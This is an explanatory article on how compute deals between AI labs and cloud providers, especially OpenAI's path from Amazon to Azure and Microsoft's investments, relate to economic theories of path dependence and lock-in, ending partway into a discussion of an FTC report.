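# How early cloud compute deals shaped the structure of frontier AI

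## What is a compute deal, and what would make the AI industry path dependent?

A compute deal is a long-term contract that gives an AI lab the computing power, or "compute", it needs to train and run its models. Since 2016, the labs that build the most capable models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have signed such deals with chip makers and with cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centres. Besides paying money, many labs gave shares in themselves, promised to use no other provider, or committed to spend a fixed sum over several years.

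Few companies can supply as much compute as the leading AI labs need, and several of those suppliers are now also investors in the labs. One explanation is that frontier AI is so expensive that a few rich suppliers, and a few labs attached to them, would have come to dominate in any case. Another is that particular early choices, some nearly accidental, set the industry on one of several possible courses, and later steps made that course hard to leave. Economists call the second kind of outcome path dependent. Deciding between these explanations requires understanding why the labs want so much hardware, as well as some economics from the 1980s that began with the study of typewriters.

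### Why frontier models need clusters of chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers feed it vast amounts of data, usually text, and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, a procedure measures the errors and adjusts the numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. Each round takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), do many of these operations at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and notes that performance improves fairly predictably as developers use more compute.

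Training a frontier AI model takes far more than a hundred chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies the leading AI system in March 2025 as Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and a theoretical speed of 2 × 10^20 operations a second, or about 10^15 per chip. At that speed, a single chip would need some 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government. Colossus would need just under six days at its theoretical speed, which no real system sustains. The chips also have to sit close together on fast connections, because they constantly exchange results and communicating over distance wastes time. A group of chips connected in this way to work as one system is called a cluster.

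Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in the Colossus cluster cost $7 billion and that it needs 300 megawatts of power, about what 250,000 households use. They found that the cost of leading systems had roughly doubled every year since 2019, when the leader was Summit, a machine with 27,648 chips at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory. Over the same years, companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from 40% to 80%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares may be somewhat off, but the shift toward companies is hardly in doubt.

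AI companies need compute to run models as well as to train them. Each question a user asks a trained model requires a further calculation, called inference. One inference uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular model performs billions of them, and Sastry and colleagues judge that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference. A large training run needs one big block of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference can use less tightly linked hardware, but the amount needed grows with the number of customers.

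A frontier lab can divide its compute spending differently from the world as a whole. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI also found that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final training runs for released models used only a small share of research compute, and most of the rest went to experiments. So a lab needs a lot of compute all year, even when it has nothing new to sell.

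Young labs rent compute and pay monthly because they have little revenue, and building their own cluster would take billions of dollars before the first experiment, as well as land, power and engineers who know how to run it. The hardware also becomes outdated quickly. In data from Pilz and colleagues, performance per chip in the leading systems rose about 1.6-fold a year. Sastry and colleagues report that in early 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental market outside China, and most major developers of large models either belonged to one of them or had a "compute partnership" with one.

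### Four ways to get compute

In plain rental, the simplest arrangement, the lab pays by the hour for the chips it uses and can stop at any time. The provider makes no commitment either, so in a shortage it may have no chips left to rent to the lab.

Under committed spend, the lab promises to spend at least a set amount with one supplier over a set period. In exchange, it can expect a lower price and a firmer claim on capacity, and the supplier can build new data centres knowing that someone will pay for them. Much of the risk passes to the lab, which still owes the rest of what it promised even if another company offers better chips at half the price in the second year.

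In a compute-for-equity deal, the supplier also takes a stake in the lab and pays for it with cash, computing credit or both. Microsoft's backing of OpenAI is the best-known example. Much of the money then returns to the supplier as payment for computing, a pattern known as circular spending. Suppose a provider invests $1 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and the computing costs the provider $600 million. The provider has in effect paid $600 million for shares priced at $1 billion, and the lab has received $1 billion worth of computing before earning anything. Both sides can come out well ahead, but the lab has chosen its supplier and its shareholder in a single decision, and it can't easily revisit one choice without the other.

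The remaining option is ownership, where the lab buys its chips and builds, or at least controls, the data centre that houses them. No provider can then raise the price or give the capacity to someone else. But the lab must find the capital in advance, and it still depends on chipmakers.

Real arrangements mix these. A lab may rent by the hour from one company while owing a committed sum to another that also holds its shares. This mixture was already common by the summer of 2023. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in the start-up Inflection AI, Nvidia and Oracle in Cohere, and Google's parent Alphabet in Anthropic.

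Because of the mixing, one company may own a chip, another may use it, and a third may decide what it does. For instance, a lab's model often reaches customers through a partner's cloud, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the lab may be unable to move that capacity to its own research. A count of the chips "used by" a lab can therefore overstate how many the lab controls.

### The typewriter keyboard

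Path dependence entered economics through a short article about typing. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defined a path-dependent sequence of economic changes as one in which remote events, including those governed largely by chance, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Its example was the QWERTY layout, which is used on nearly every English keyboard and named for its first six letters.

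Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. The metal arms that struck the paper jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the letters to reduce jams. The arms maker Remington agreed to manufacture the machine in 1873, but it sold badly. At the start of the 1880s there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and inventors were introducing machines with no arms to jam, some of which had a more sensible keyboard.

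Touch typing changed the situation when it arrived late in the 1880s, with its first teachers using the Remington layout. David identified three features of what followed. First, a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keys, which David called technical interrelatedness. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more worth buying, and each machine sold made the layout more worth learning, so the whole system became cheaper as it grew. Third, manufacturers could change a layout cheaply, but trained typists could not easily unlearn one. The main makers of rival designs therefore began offering QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905.

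David also claimed that the industry had settled too early "on the wrong system". This is the weaker half of his article. It relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a later layout, the Dvorak keyboard, paid for itself within ten days. The economic historian Douglas Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed in 1990 that those experiments were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. They did not, however, answer David's explanation of how QWERTY won. According to *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), the layout was about as good a solution to the jamming problem of 1873 as its designers could have managed. QWERTY is thus decent evidence that a small early lead can last for a century, but poor evidence that the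 lead went to a bad keyboard. People often conflate these two claims when they talk about AI as well.

### Arthur's model, with numbers

Economists had long known that some industries favour whoever is already ahead. According to W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute, Alfred Marshall guessed in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but Marshall couldn't say which firm that would be. Arthur followed the market one customer at a time, first in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in the standard reference, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

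Two technologies, A and B, compete. Users arrive one by one in random order, and each picks a technology for good. Half of them are of type R and prefer A; the other half are of type S and prefer B. Every earlier adopter of a technology makes it slightly more valuable to the next person, because its makers learn from use or because more people can share it. With illustrative numbers, and with a and b standing for the number of people who have already chosen A and B, the values are:

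| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R user | 10 + 0.2a | 8 + 0.2b |
| S user | 8 + 0.2a | 10 + 0.2b |

The first S user to arrive chooses B, which is worth 10 to her, over A, which is worth 8. A later S user chooses A instead when 8 + 0.2a exceeds 10 + 0.2b, which happens when a − b is greater than 10. Once A leads by 11, S users therefore choose A as well. Each of them adds to A's lead, so nobody picks B again and the market is locked in to A. By symmetry, a lead of 11 for B locks the market in to B.

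With 22 users, 11 of each type, the outcome depends on the order in which they arrive. If the R users come first, A leads by 11 when the first S user arrives. She compares 10.2 for A with 10 for B and chooses A, as do the other ten S users, so A gets all 22. If the S users come first, B gets all 22. If the types alternate, neither technology ever leads by more than one, and the market splits 11 to 11. The users, their tastes and the technologies are the same in all three cases, so nobody could predict the winner from the table without knowing the order of arrival.

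When users arrive in random order, the lead rises and falls at random until one technology is 11 users ahead. This is certain to happen eventually, and takes 121 arrivals on average. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies formulas from *gambler's ruin*, an old problem in probability, to calculate each technology's chance of winning from a given lead. From an even start, each has a 50% chance of taking the whole market. If A happens to get five users ahead, its chance rises to about 73%, even though A itself has not improved.

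Chance matters much less if the types are not equally common. If six in ten arrivals are of type R, A wins almost 99 times in 100, even though the order of arrival still technically decides the outcome. So even in a market with strong feedback, chance matters only where the underlying conditions are fairly balanced. The strength of the feedback matters too. In the version that Puffert prints, each adopter adds 0.1 instead of 0.2, and a technology needs a lead of more than 20 before new arrivals who prefer the other one choose it anyway.

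In the model, the subsidy a government would need to bring an S user back to B grows with A's lead, from just over 0.2 per user when A leads by 11 to more than 18 when A leads by 100. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies stop working once the market has locked in, and that a large subsidy, if it works at all, may just shift the whole market to the other option.

Arthur acknowledged the model's limits. Its users cannot wait for a technology to mature and do not consider what later users will do. Nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can set their prices or promote them. That last assumption is far from true of the compute market, where companies own and sell every option.

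### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

Liebowitz and Margolis focused their criticism on ownership. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, discusses another of Arthur's tables, in which all users are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter, and its value rises slowly as more people adopt it. Technology B is worth only 4 to the first adopter, but its value rises three times as fast, so after 90 adoptions B would be worth 31 and A only 19. The first user chooses A, which gives the next user even more reason to choose it, so B is never adopted even though it would eventually be worth more.

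Liebowitz and Margolis asked why anyone would accept that outcome. If users know the table and expect many others to follow, they can choose B from the beginning. If users don't know it but B's owner does, the owner can sell B below cost to early customers and recover the money later, once B has become the more valuable product. The loss Arthur describes is therefore also a profit opportunity for someone. For a bad outcome to persist, someone must know enough to see the mistake, but nobody must be able to profit from correcting it. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this combination was rare.

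They divided path dependence into three degrees and illustrated them with home video recorders. Buyers in the 1970s chose between two incompatible formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, and VHS came to dominate the market.

- First-degree path dependence: the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck. The early choice had lasting effects, but nobody lost by it.
- Second-degree: Betamax turned out to be better, but no one could have known this when the choice was made. People may regret the result, but given what they knew it was no mistake.
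- Third-degree: enough people knew, or could have found out, that Betamax was better, and a workable way of switching to it existed, yet the market went to VHS anyway. Here there was an error and someone could have put it right.

Only the third degree, on their view, amounts to a failure of the market. The other two are everywhere and call for no remedy.

In their account, Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape. After the television maker RCA brought out a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Sony lost its two-year lead to a product that customers liked better, even though people wanted to swap tapes and so had reason to buy the more common format. Anyone who argues that an industry's first big deal must have settled its future has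 to explain why Betamax's early lead did not settle the market for video recorders.

Puffert makes two replies that matter for AI. First, foresight is worst for new products in untested markets, which is also where path dependence is most likely, so there may be no well-informed owner to steer everyone to the better technology. Second, path dependence matters for more than efficiency. Two outcomes can be equally good for the economy as a whole but enrich different companies, and Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees don't account for that difference. A government that cares who controls frontier AI may therefore care a great deal about an accident that an economist would classify as harmless first-degree path dependence.

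Compute-for-equity deals fit Liebowitz and Margolis's account of path dependence better than Arthur's. A cloud provider that gives credits to a young lab accepts a loss on an early customer in the hope of a larger gain later. This makes it less likely that the industry has accidentally become locked into a plainly inferior technology. But the best provider won't necessarily win, since the one that can afford the largest early losses may simply be the richest.

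### How suppliers and customers come to depend on each other

A compute deal has two parties or a handful, unlike the crowds of users discussed so far, so the economics of contracts is more relevant. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's (2009) Nobel lecture, starts from the difference between generic and specific assets. An asset is specific if moving it to another use or customer would reduce its value. Williamson's examples include physical equipment, sites, the skills people build by working together, and capacity that a supplier dedicates to one customer.

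Before anyone invests, a buyer may have many bidders to choose from. Once the buyer and its chosen supplier have invested in assets that suit only each other, the buyer no longer has that choice, even when the contract comes up for renewal. Williamson called this the fundamental transformation. Oliver Hart, another Nobel laureate, gave UBS the example of a coal mine, which cannot move. Before a power plant is built beside it, the mine's owner can bargain with the many power companies that might build one. Afterward, the owner bargains mostly with the company that built the plant.

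Contracts offer only limited protection, because no one can write terms for everything that might happen over ten years. They work well enough in ordinary times, but when something large and unforeseen happens, each party has a reason to press the other for better terms, and neither can easily leave. Williamson's theory predicts that firms in this position will move beyond simple purchases to longer contracts with guarantees on both sides or, at the extreme, a merger.

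AI chips are not highly specific assets. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. A provider that loses one lab can therefore rent its GPUs to many others, at least while chips are scarce. Other investments are harder to reuse. A lab that has tuned its software to one provider's chips and network has to redo some of that work if it switches, and its engineers have to learn the new system. A provider that has built a very large site for one lab's training runs may struggle to fill it with smaller customers.

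Labs and their compute providers depend on each other, though not always equally, and the balance can shift. A small lab with one provider needs that provider much more than the provider needs it. The balance is different for a lab spending on Anthropic's scale, because few other customers could replace a buyer of that size. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

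### Three tests for the AI industry

Vipra and Korinek offer a rival explanation for the industry's shape that doesn't depend on historical accidents. Training a leading model is a huge fixed cost, and serving one more customer adds very little to it, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. By this logic, there would be few frontier labs regardless of how the early deals turned out. But economies of scale are much better at predicting how many companies will lead than which ones, and the early deals might have made a difference to which ones did. Three tests help to distinguish the two explanations.

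*Could the early choice easily have gone otherwise?* Showing this takes evidence from the time of the decision, such as rival offers, terms that nearly fell through, or a founder's private doubts. Being able to imagine a different history now is not enough. As in Arthur's model with uneven numbers, if nearly everything favoured one outcome, a different early deal would probably have led to the same result. A lab had little choice if only one supplier had enough chips and money.

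*Did the choice reinforce itself?* Some mechanism must have made choosing a supplier, or being chosen by one, more attractive the next time. Capital might have bought a larger cluster, which produced a better model, which attracted more customers and then more capital. Software and habits might also have gradually built up around one company's machines. Persistence alone doesn't count. Puffert calls the durability of equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, since it lasts only until the equipment wears out, and AI chips go out of date quickly.

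*Was leaving costly?* Answering this means weighing the money, delay and engineering work of switching against what the lab stood to gain. If a lab moved to new suppliers soon after it wanted to, the early deal did not lock it in. But a high switching cost doesn't show that the arrangement was a mistake. Williamson presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient if no one can describe a feasible alternative that would still be worth having after the cost of getting there. He accepts that this presumption can be rebutted by showing that the obstacles are unfair, as when an incumbent created them by predatory means. A lab may stay with an expensive provider because moving would cost more than it saved, or because the provider wrote the contract to make moving that expensive, and these call for different responses from a regulator.

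## How did OpenAI come to depend on Microsoft?

OpenAI started on Amazon Web Services (AWS), moved to Microsoft's Azure in 2016, and turned to Google after Microsoft declined to subsidise a much larger project. Microsoft became its main backer only in 2019, when it invested $1 billion. Later rounds brought the total to $13 billion by January 2023. The early deals didn't lock OpenAI in, so any lock-in must date from 2019 or later.

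Much of this history came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. He sued the lab, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and cautions that the exhibits are a partial record that favours Musk's claims. Much of the testimony at the 2026 trial came from the people he was suing, who had their own reasons to present events favourably. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whose version is right. The emails are a better guide than the testimony to how close each decision was, because their writers didn't know how things would turn out.

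### Amazon first, then Azure

Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. OpenAI had named Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as a donor. "AWS seems to have sneaked in there," Nadella wrote. Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure, was then five years old, and Microsoft was trying to catch up with Amazon in market share.

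Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, according to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, and the contract was due for renewal that September. Nadella approached Altman. In late August, Altman told Musk he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years and asked whether he minded leaving Amazon. Musk said he slightly preferred Microsoft, mostly because he thought less of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, than of Nadella. Altman objected to Amazon's contract terms, especially on marketing, and added that its offering "wasn't that good technically anyway".

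In its public announcement, OpenAI (2016) praised Azure's hardware and said Azure would become its primary cloud platform for deep learning. Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (2016) attributed the choice to Microsoft's research and mix of computing services. Inside Microsoft, staff saw a chance to win a high-profile customer from a rival and hoped for a "halo effect" on the launch of Azure's GPU machines. At the trial, Nadella described the arrangement as a loss leader that he hoped would bring a marketing benefit, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

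The gift cost Microsoft much less than it was worth to OpenAI. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes emails in which Microsoft executives described the deal as $60 million of Azure services for $10 million, which fits Altman's figure of a $50 million donation. OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU-hour, against a list price of $1.15. Microsoft projected a loss of only $15 million over three years, so it must have expected to spend about $25 million providing the service. But that projection was based on a certain pattern of use, and OpenAI was on course to use up three years' worth of computing in half the time.

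OpenAI nearly renewed with Amazon instead. The two companies' offers were about the same size, and OpenAI's choice depended on a dispute over marketing, a technical preference and Musk's opinion of two chief executives. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, small events like these decide the winner. But users in that model never switch, whereas OpenAI had moved much of its work elsewhere within a year and a half.

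### The project Microsoft turned down

In 2016, OpenAI planned over the next few years to spend only a "tiny fraction" of the $1 billion its backers had pledged, according to a Reuters report in Gadgets 360's *Microsoft Partners With Elon Musk-Backed Startup OpenAI* (2016). That plan changed because of OpenAI's attempt to beat the best human players at Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five.

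Musk called Nadella in June 2017 to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, and thought afterwards that there was "a good chance" Microsoft would agree. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat an elite player at Dota 2, and Nadella sent his congratulations. Later that month Altman asked him for enough computing power to take on the full five-on-five game. Altman estimated that this would cost about $300 million at Azure's list prices, and said OpenAI could fund some of that "but not that much".

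Staff working for Jason Zander, who ran Azure, projected that the deal would lose about $150 million, ten times the loss on the 2016 deal. Zander told Nadella that this "frankly makes it a non-starter". He had wanted to go ahead if the deal broke even, or if he could justify the loss as a marketing expense. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes an email in which he wrote that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense at that price. Microsoft's publicity staff were also wary, because they had understood earlier guidance from Nadella to mean that the company did not want to promote "machines beating humans".

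Altman then proposed a smaller deal, in which OpenAI would share its technology with Microsoft's Xbox games division in return for more sponsorship of the Dota work. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits that OpenAI now wanted.

In January 2018 Microsoft's leaders argued over whether to keep OpenAI as a customer. Nadella thought the lab was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or other customers. But he couldn't tell what its research was or how it might help Microsoft, which was "just renting/discounting" hardware to the lab and learning nothing from the arrangement. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Musk was telling people that OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full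 range of human abilities. Scott doubted it, and so did Harry Shum, the head of AI research, who had visited the lab a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough.

The argument for paying was mostly about Amazon. A colleague had noticed OpenAI staff visiting the side of Seattle where Amazon has its headquarters, and Scott worried that they would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Azure as they left. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) describes a thread in which Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would then "land with some big new innovation that is shared with our competition".

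Microsoft declined, and OpenAI ran the Dota project with Google, though Microsoft had been watching a different rival. According to GeekWire, Scott recalled in 2026 testimony that, as of March 2018, OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google.

The $300 million request never came close to succeeding, but the smaller one might have, since it asked for no more than the discount Microsoft had granted in 2016. It failed because no division would sponsor it. If one had, OpenAI would probably have stayed on Azure for another year or two at a steep discount. But Microsoft would still have had no shares in the lab and no clear right to its main research, which was what Nadella and Scott were unhappy about.

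### A lab in search of a bigger computer

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that the Dota win led the founders to realise that further progress would "need a big computer", and that they began discussing "outlandish ideas" for getting one, including turning the lab into a business. Donations had not provided anything on that scale. Musk, the most prominent donor, gave $38 million in total, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI’s founding* (2026). That is about an eighth of the list price of the computing that Altman had requested for a single project.

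Musk was one possible backer. Sutskever testified that Musk did not object to a for-profit company but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. The other founders refused. According to a timeline that OpenAI published in response to his lawsuit, Musk said in January 2018 that the lab would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, his car company. A merger would have tied OpenAI to an owner with its own money and its own use for AI before Microsoft had invested anything. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Sutskever told the court a merger "would kill a dream". Musk left the board in February 2018.

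The founders' refusal to give up control seems to have been the main obstacle to that deal. Both sides thought OpenAI needed a large sum of money. Musk told the others in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money. Altman was defending himself, but his account of the need for money agrees with Musk's own messages. This supports the economies-of-scale explanation, that any lab that wanted to stay at the frontier would have needed a very rich partner, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's partner was Microsoft.

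In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new "capped profit" company under the nonprofit, which could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. Scott had heard about the plan over dinner with Altman the year before. At that dinner he also learned that Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a Microsoft board member, was investing, and that OpenAI hoped to raise $500 million. Microsoft still had what Scott called a "substantial amount of diligence" to do before it would commit.

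### Why Microsoft changed its mind

The clearest explanation of Microsoft's reversal is an email that Scott sent to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, on 12 June 2019. It was not in Musk's selection of documents but later became public in the Google antitrust case. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), as the exchange is titled, describes Microsoft's attempt to copy BERT, a language model built by Google. Although Microsoft had the design, it needed about six months to train the large version, which had 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months, so Scott reckoned it had gained a year to put BERT into its products and move on to bigger models. He could already see the effect in Google's search results and Gmail's auto-complete, and he judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind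 the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

Scott also acknowledged that he had been dismissive in 2018 when OpenAI and Google's two AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, were competing at games. "That was a mistake," he wrote, because the labs had then used the infrastructure they built for games to make language models that Microsoft couldn't easily reproduce. Part of the Dota project's value was in the systems OpenAI had to build for it, which nobody at Microsoft had counted when they weighed its cost against the publicity. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained why he wanted to do the deal, and copied in the chief financial officer, Amy Hood.

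That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. In a confidential memo, which became an exhibit at the trial, they warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. Without OpenAI, Scott wrote, "gaps in experience and talent" would make a programme of Microsoft's own "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would push the system hard enough to show Microsoft's engineers what to build next. Microsoft had no such customer, while Google's own research groups filled that role there.

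Gates preferred that Microsoft build AI itself rather than bet so much on an outside lab. Nadella recalled in a deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". In-house development was a real option for one of the world's richest software companies, but Nadella and Scott overruled Gates because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the other approaches of the time. Scott, whose alarm helped to carry the decision, had seen little value in OpenAI 17 months earlier. Microsoft had taken six months to copy BERT, and the decision could plausibly have gone the other way if it had taken six weeks.

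Musk's lawyers read the emails differently. According to TechCentral.ie, they planned to argue that Microsoft put up money only once a profit looked possible. The emails partly support this. In July 2019 Hood wrote that the cap on investors' returns was "larger than 90% of public companies" and so hardly a constraint, and that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money by selling it Azure services. But profit already mattered to Microsoft in 2017, when Zander wanted half a billion dollars of new revenue. The change by 2019 was that Microsoft's leaders believed they were further behind Google.

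In July 2019, the two companies announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion. In return, Microsoft received exclusive cloud rights, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and a veto over certain major decisions. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, that the two would develop supercomputing technology together, and that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for selling the results. The deal resolved most of Microsoft's concerns from 2018, because Microsoft would learn from OpenAI's work and share in the results, and OpenAI could no longer move to Amazon.

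OpenAI's alternatives in 2019 look weaker than Microsoft's. Nadella told the court that no one else was willing to fund the lab, though GeekWire reports this as part of his defence of the partnership, so he had a motive to say it. The funding figures support his claim. After the deal, Microsoft accounted for 85% of the money that investors had contributed. If that share counts the full $1 billion, all the others together had put in less than $180 million, well short of the $500 million that Altman had hoped to raise. Google could have afforded more, but it already had two leading AI groups and the infrastructure to train their models, so it had much less reason to invest in a third. Amazon is harder to rule out, because Microsoft's executives had feared losing OpenAI to it for years. But their fear shows only that they thought Amazon might want the lab, not that Amazon would have offered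 a billion dollars.

The 2019 choice therefore depended less on chance than the one in 2016. In the terms of Arthur's model, the odds were already uneven, because Microsoft was the only company that could afford a frontier lab, knew it was behind, and had no such lab of its own. Chance still affected the timing and whether Nadella listened to Scott or to Gates.

### From the supercomputer to $10 billion

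Within six months of the deal, the companies had built their first AI supercomputer together. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a language model far more capable than the ones that had first interested Nadella and Scott. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, and Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The following month Nadella told colleagues that they should think about Musk's point. By then, OpenAI would have had to renegotiate the 2019 contract to offer the model through several clouds.

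In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can" so that it would be keen to invest again soon. He would hardly have written this if a rival bidder had been waiting. In March Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Neither company disclosed the round until January 2023, when Fortune (2023) was also reporting talks on a further investment of up to $10 billion.

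By 2022, further money from Microsoft depended on sales. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, noted at the time that the goal people cited most inside the company was $100 million in revenue. According to Murati, Altman told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify the next investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. The lab must have seen a smaller investment, or none, as a real risk, since it reorganised part of its work to avoid it.

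Microsoft and OpenAI started negotiating the $10 billion investment in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The chatbot reached 100 million users within two months, and Microsoft completed the investment in late January 2023. ChatGPT's success surely made Microsoft's decision easier, and it made OpenAI's need for compute more urgent. Around the end of January, Altman told Nadella that the service had reached its limit of six million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

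Judging by the order of events, early access to a dedicated cluster seems to have produced the models that brought the next investment. Microsoft's money paid for the cluster, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it, and five months after licensing GPT-3, Microsoft was negotiating to invest more. That second investment, in 2021, paid for two more years of work, which led to a product that more people wanted than OpenAI could serve. The evidence is weakest for the connection between GPT-3 and the 2021 round. GPT-3 was the obvious thing OpenAI had to sell, but Altman's email from those talks is about making money for Microsoft and does not name the model as the reason for investing.

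The feedback loop began with little help from Azure. OpenAI did the research that persuaded Nadella and Scott before they invested, when it had left Azure for Google. The Dota project also shows that another provider could supply OpenAI with large-scale computing. If Google or Amazon had paid for a dedicated cluster in 2019, much the same sequence might have followed on its machines. So the loop explains how OpenAI stayed ahead better than it explains why Microsoft was its backer. Nothing about the hardware required the 2021 and 2023 investments to come from the same company, but the exclusive contract and the work of fitting OpenAI's software to Azure linked them.

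The same feedback made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself. Microsoft's own AI teams went without the computing that OpenAI received, so the in-house programme Gates had wanted became harder to start with each round. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest again, Nadella wrote that he did not want it to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft, then a small supplier, to provide the operating system for its personal computer, and over the following years Microsoft ended up with most of the power and profit. Nadella therefore wanted the contracts to guarantee Microsoft access to OpenAI's inventions, since it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

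Nadella went ahead anyway, and Microsoft expected a good return. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) traces the $92 billion target to planning documents from early 2023. The target was about seven times the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed by then. Nadella told the jury that the return could just as easily have been zero. That may have been true in 2019, but by January 2023, when Microsoft was investing another $10 billion, there was already demand from 50 million people.

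## How do the terms of a compute deal hold a lab to its provider?

Microsoft and OpenAI kept most of their 2019 contract secret, as Amazon and Google later did with their contracts with Anthropic. The best account of what such contracts contain is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The report draws on the agreements and the internal papers explaining them, which the FTC ordered all five companies to hand over in January 2024.

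The study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied information up to September 2024, and staff added public material up to January 2025. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they warned against assuming that other deals have the same terms. Confidentiality rules also required them to redact names and many figures. They often write that "at least one" partnership had a term without saying which, so readers cannot reconstruct the full contract between any one pair.

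*Cloud service-AI partnerships*, by the lawyers Weber and Levesque, reports that all five commissioners voted to publish the FTC report. Two of them, the Republicans Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, welcomed the evidence from company documents but objected to a later part on possible effects on competition. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* quotes Ferguson's advice to read that part "with tremendous skepticism". The discussion of switching costs is in the disputed part, so it needs more checking than the list of terms.

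### Shares, and money that comes back

Each provider bought a stake in its lab, and each lab promised to buy computing from its investor. The FTC staff collected the publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Provider's investment | Lab's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
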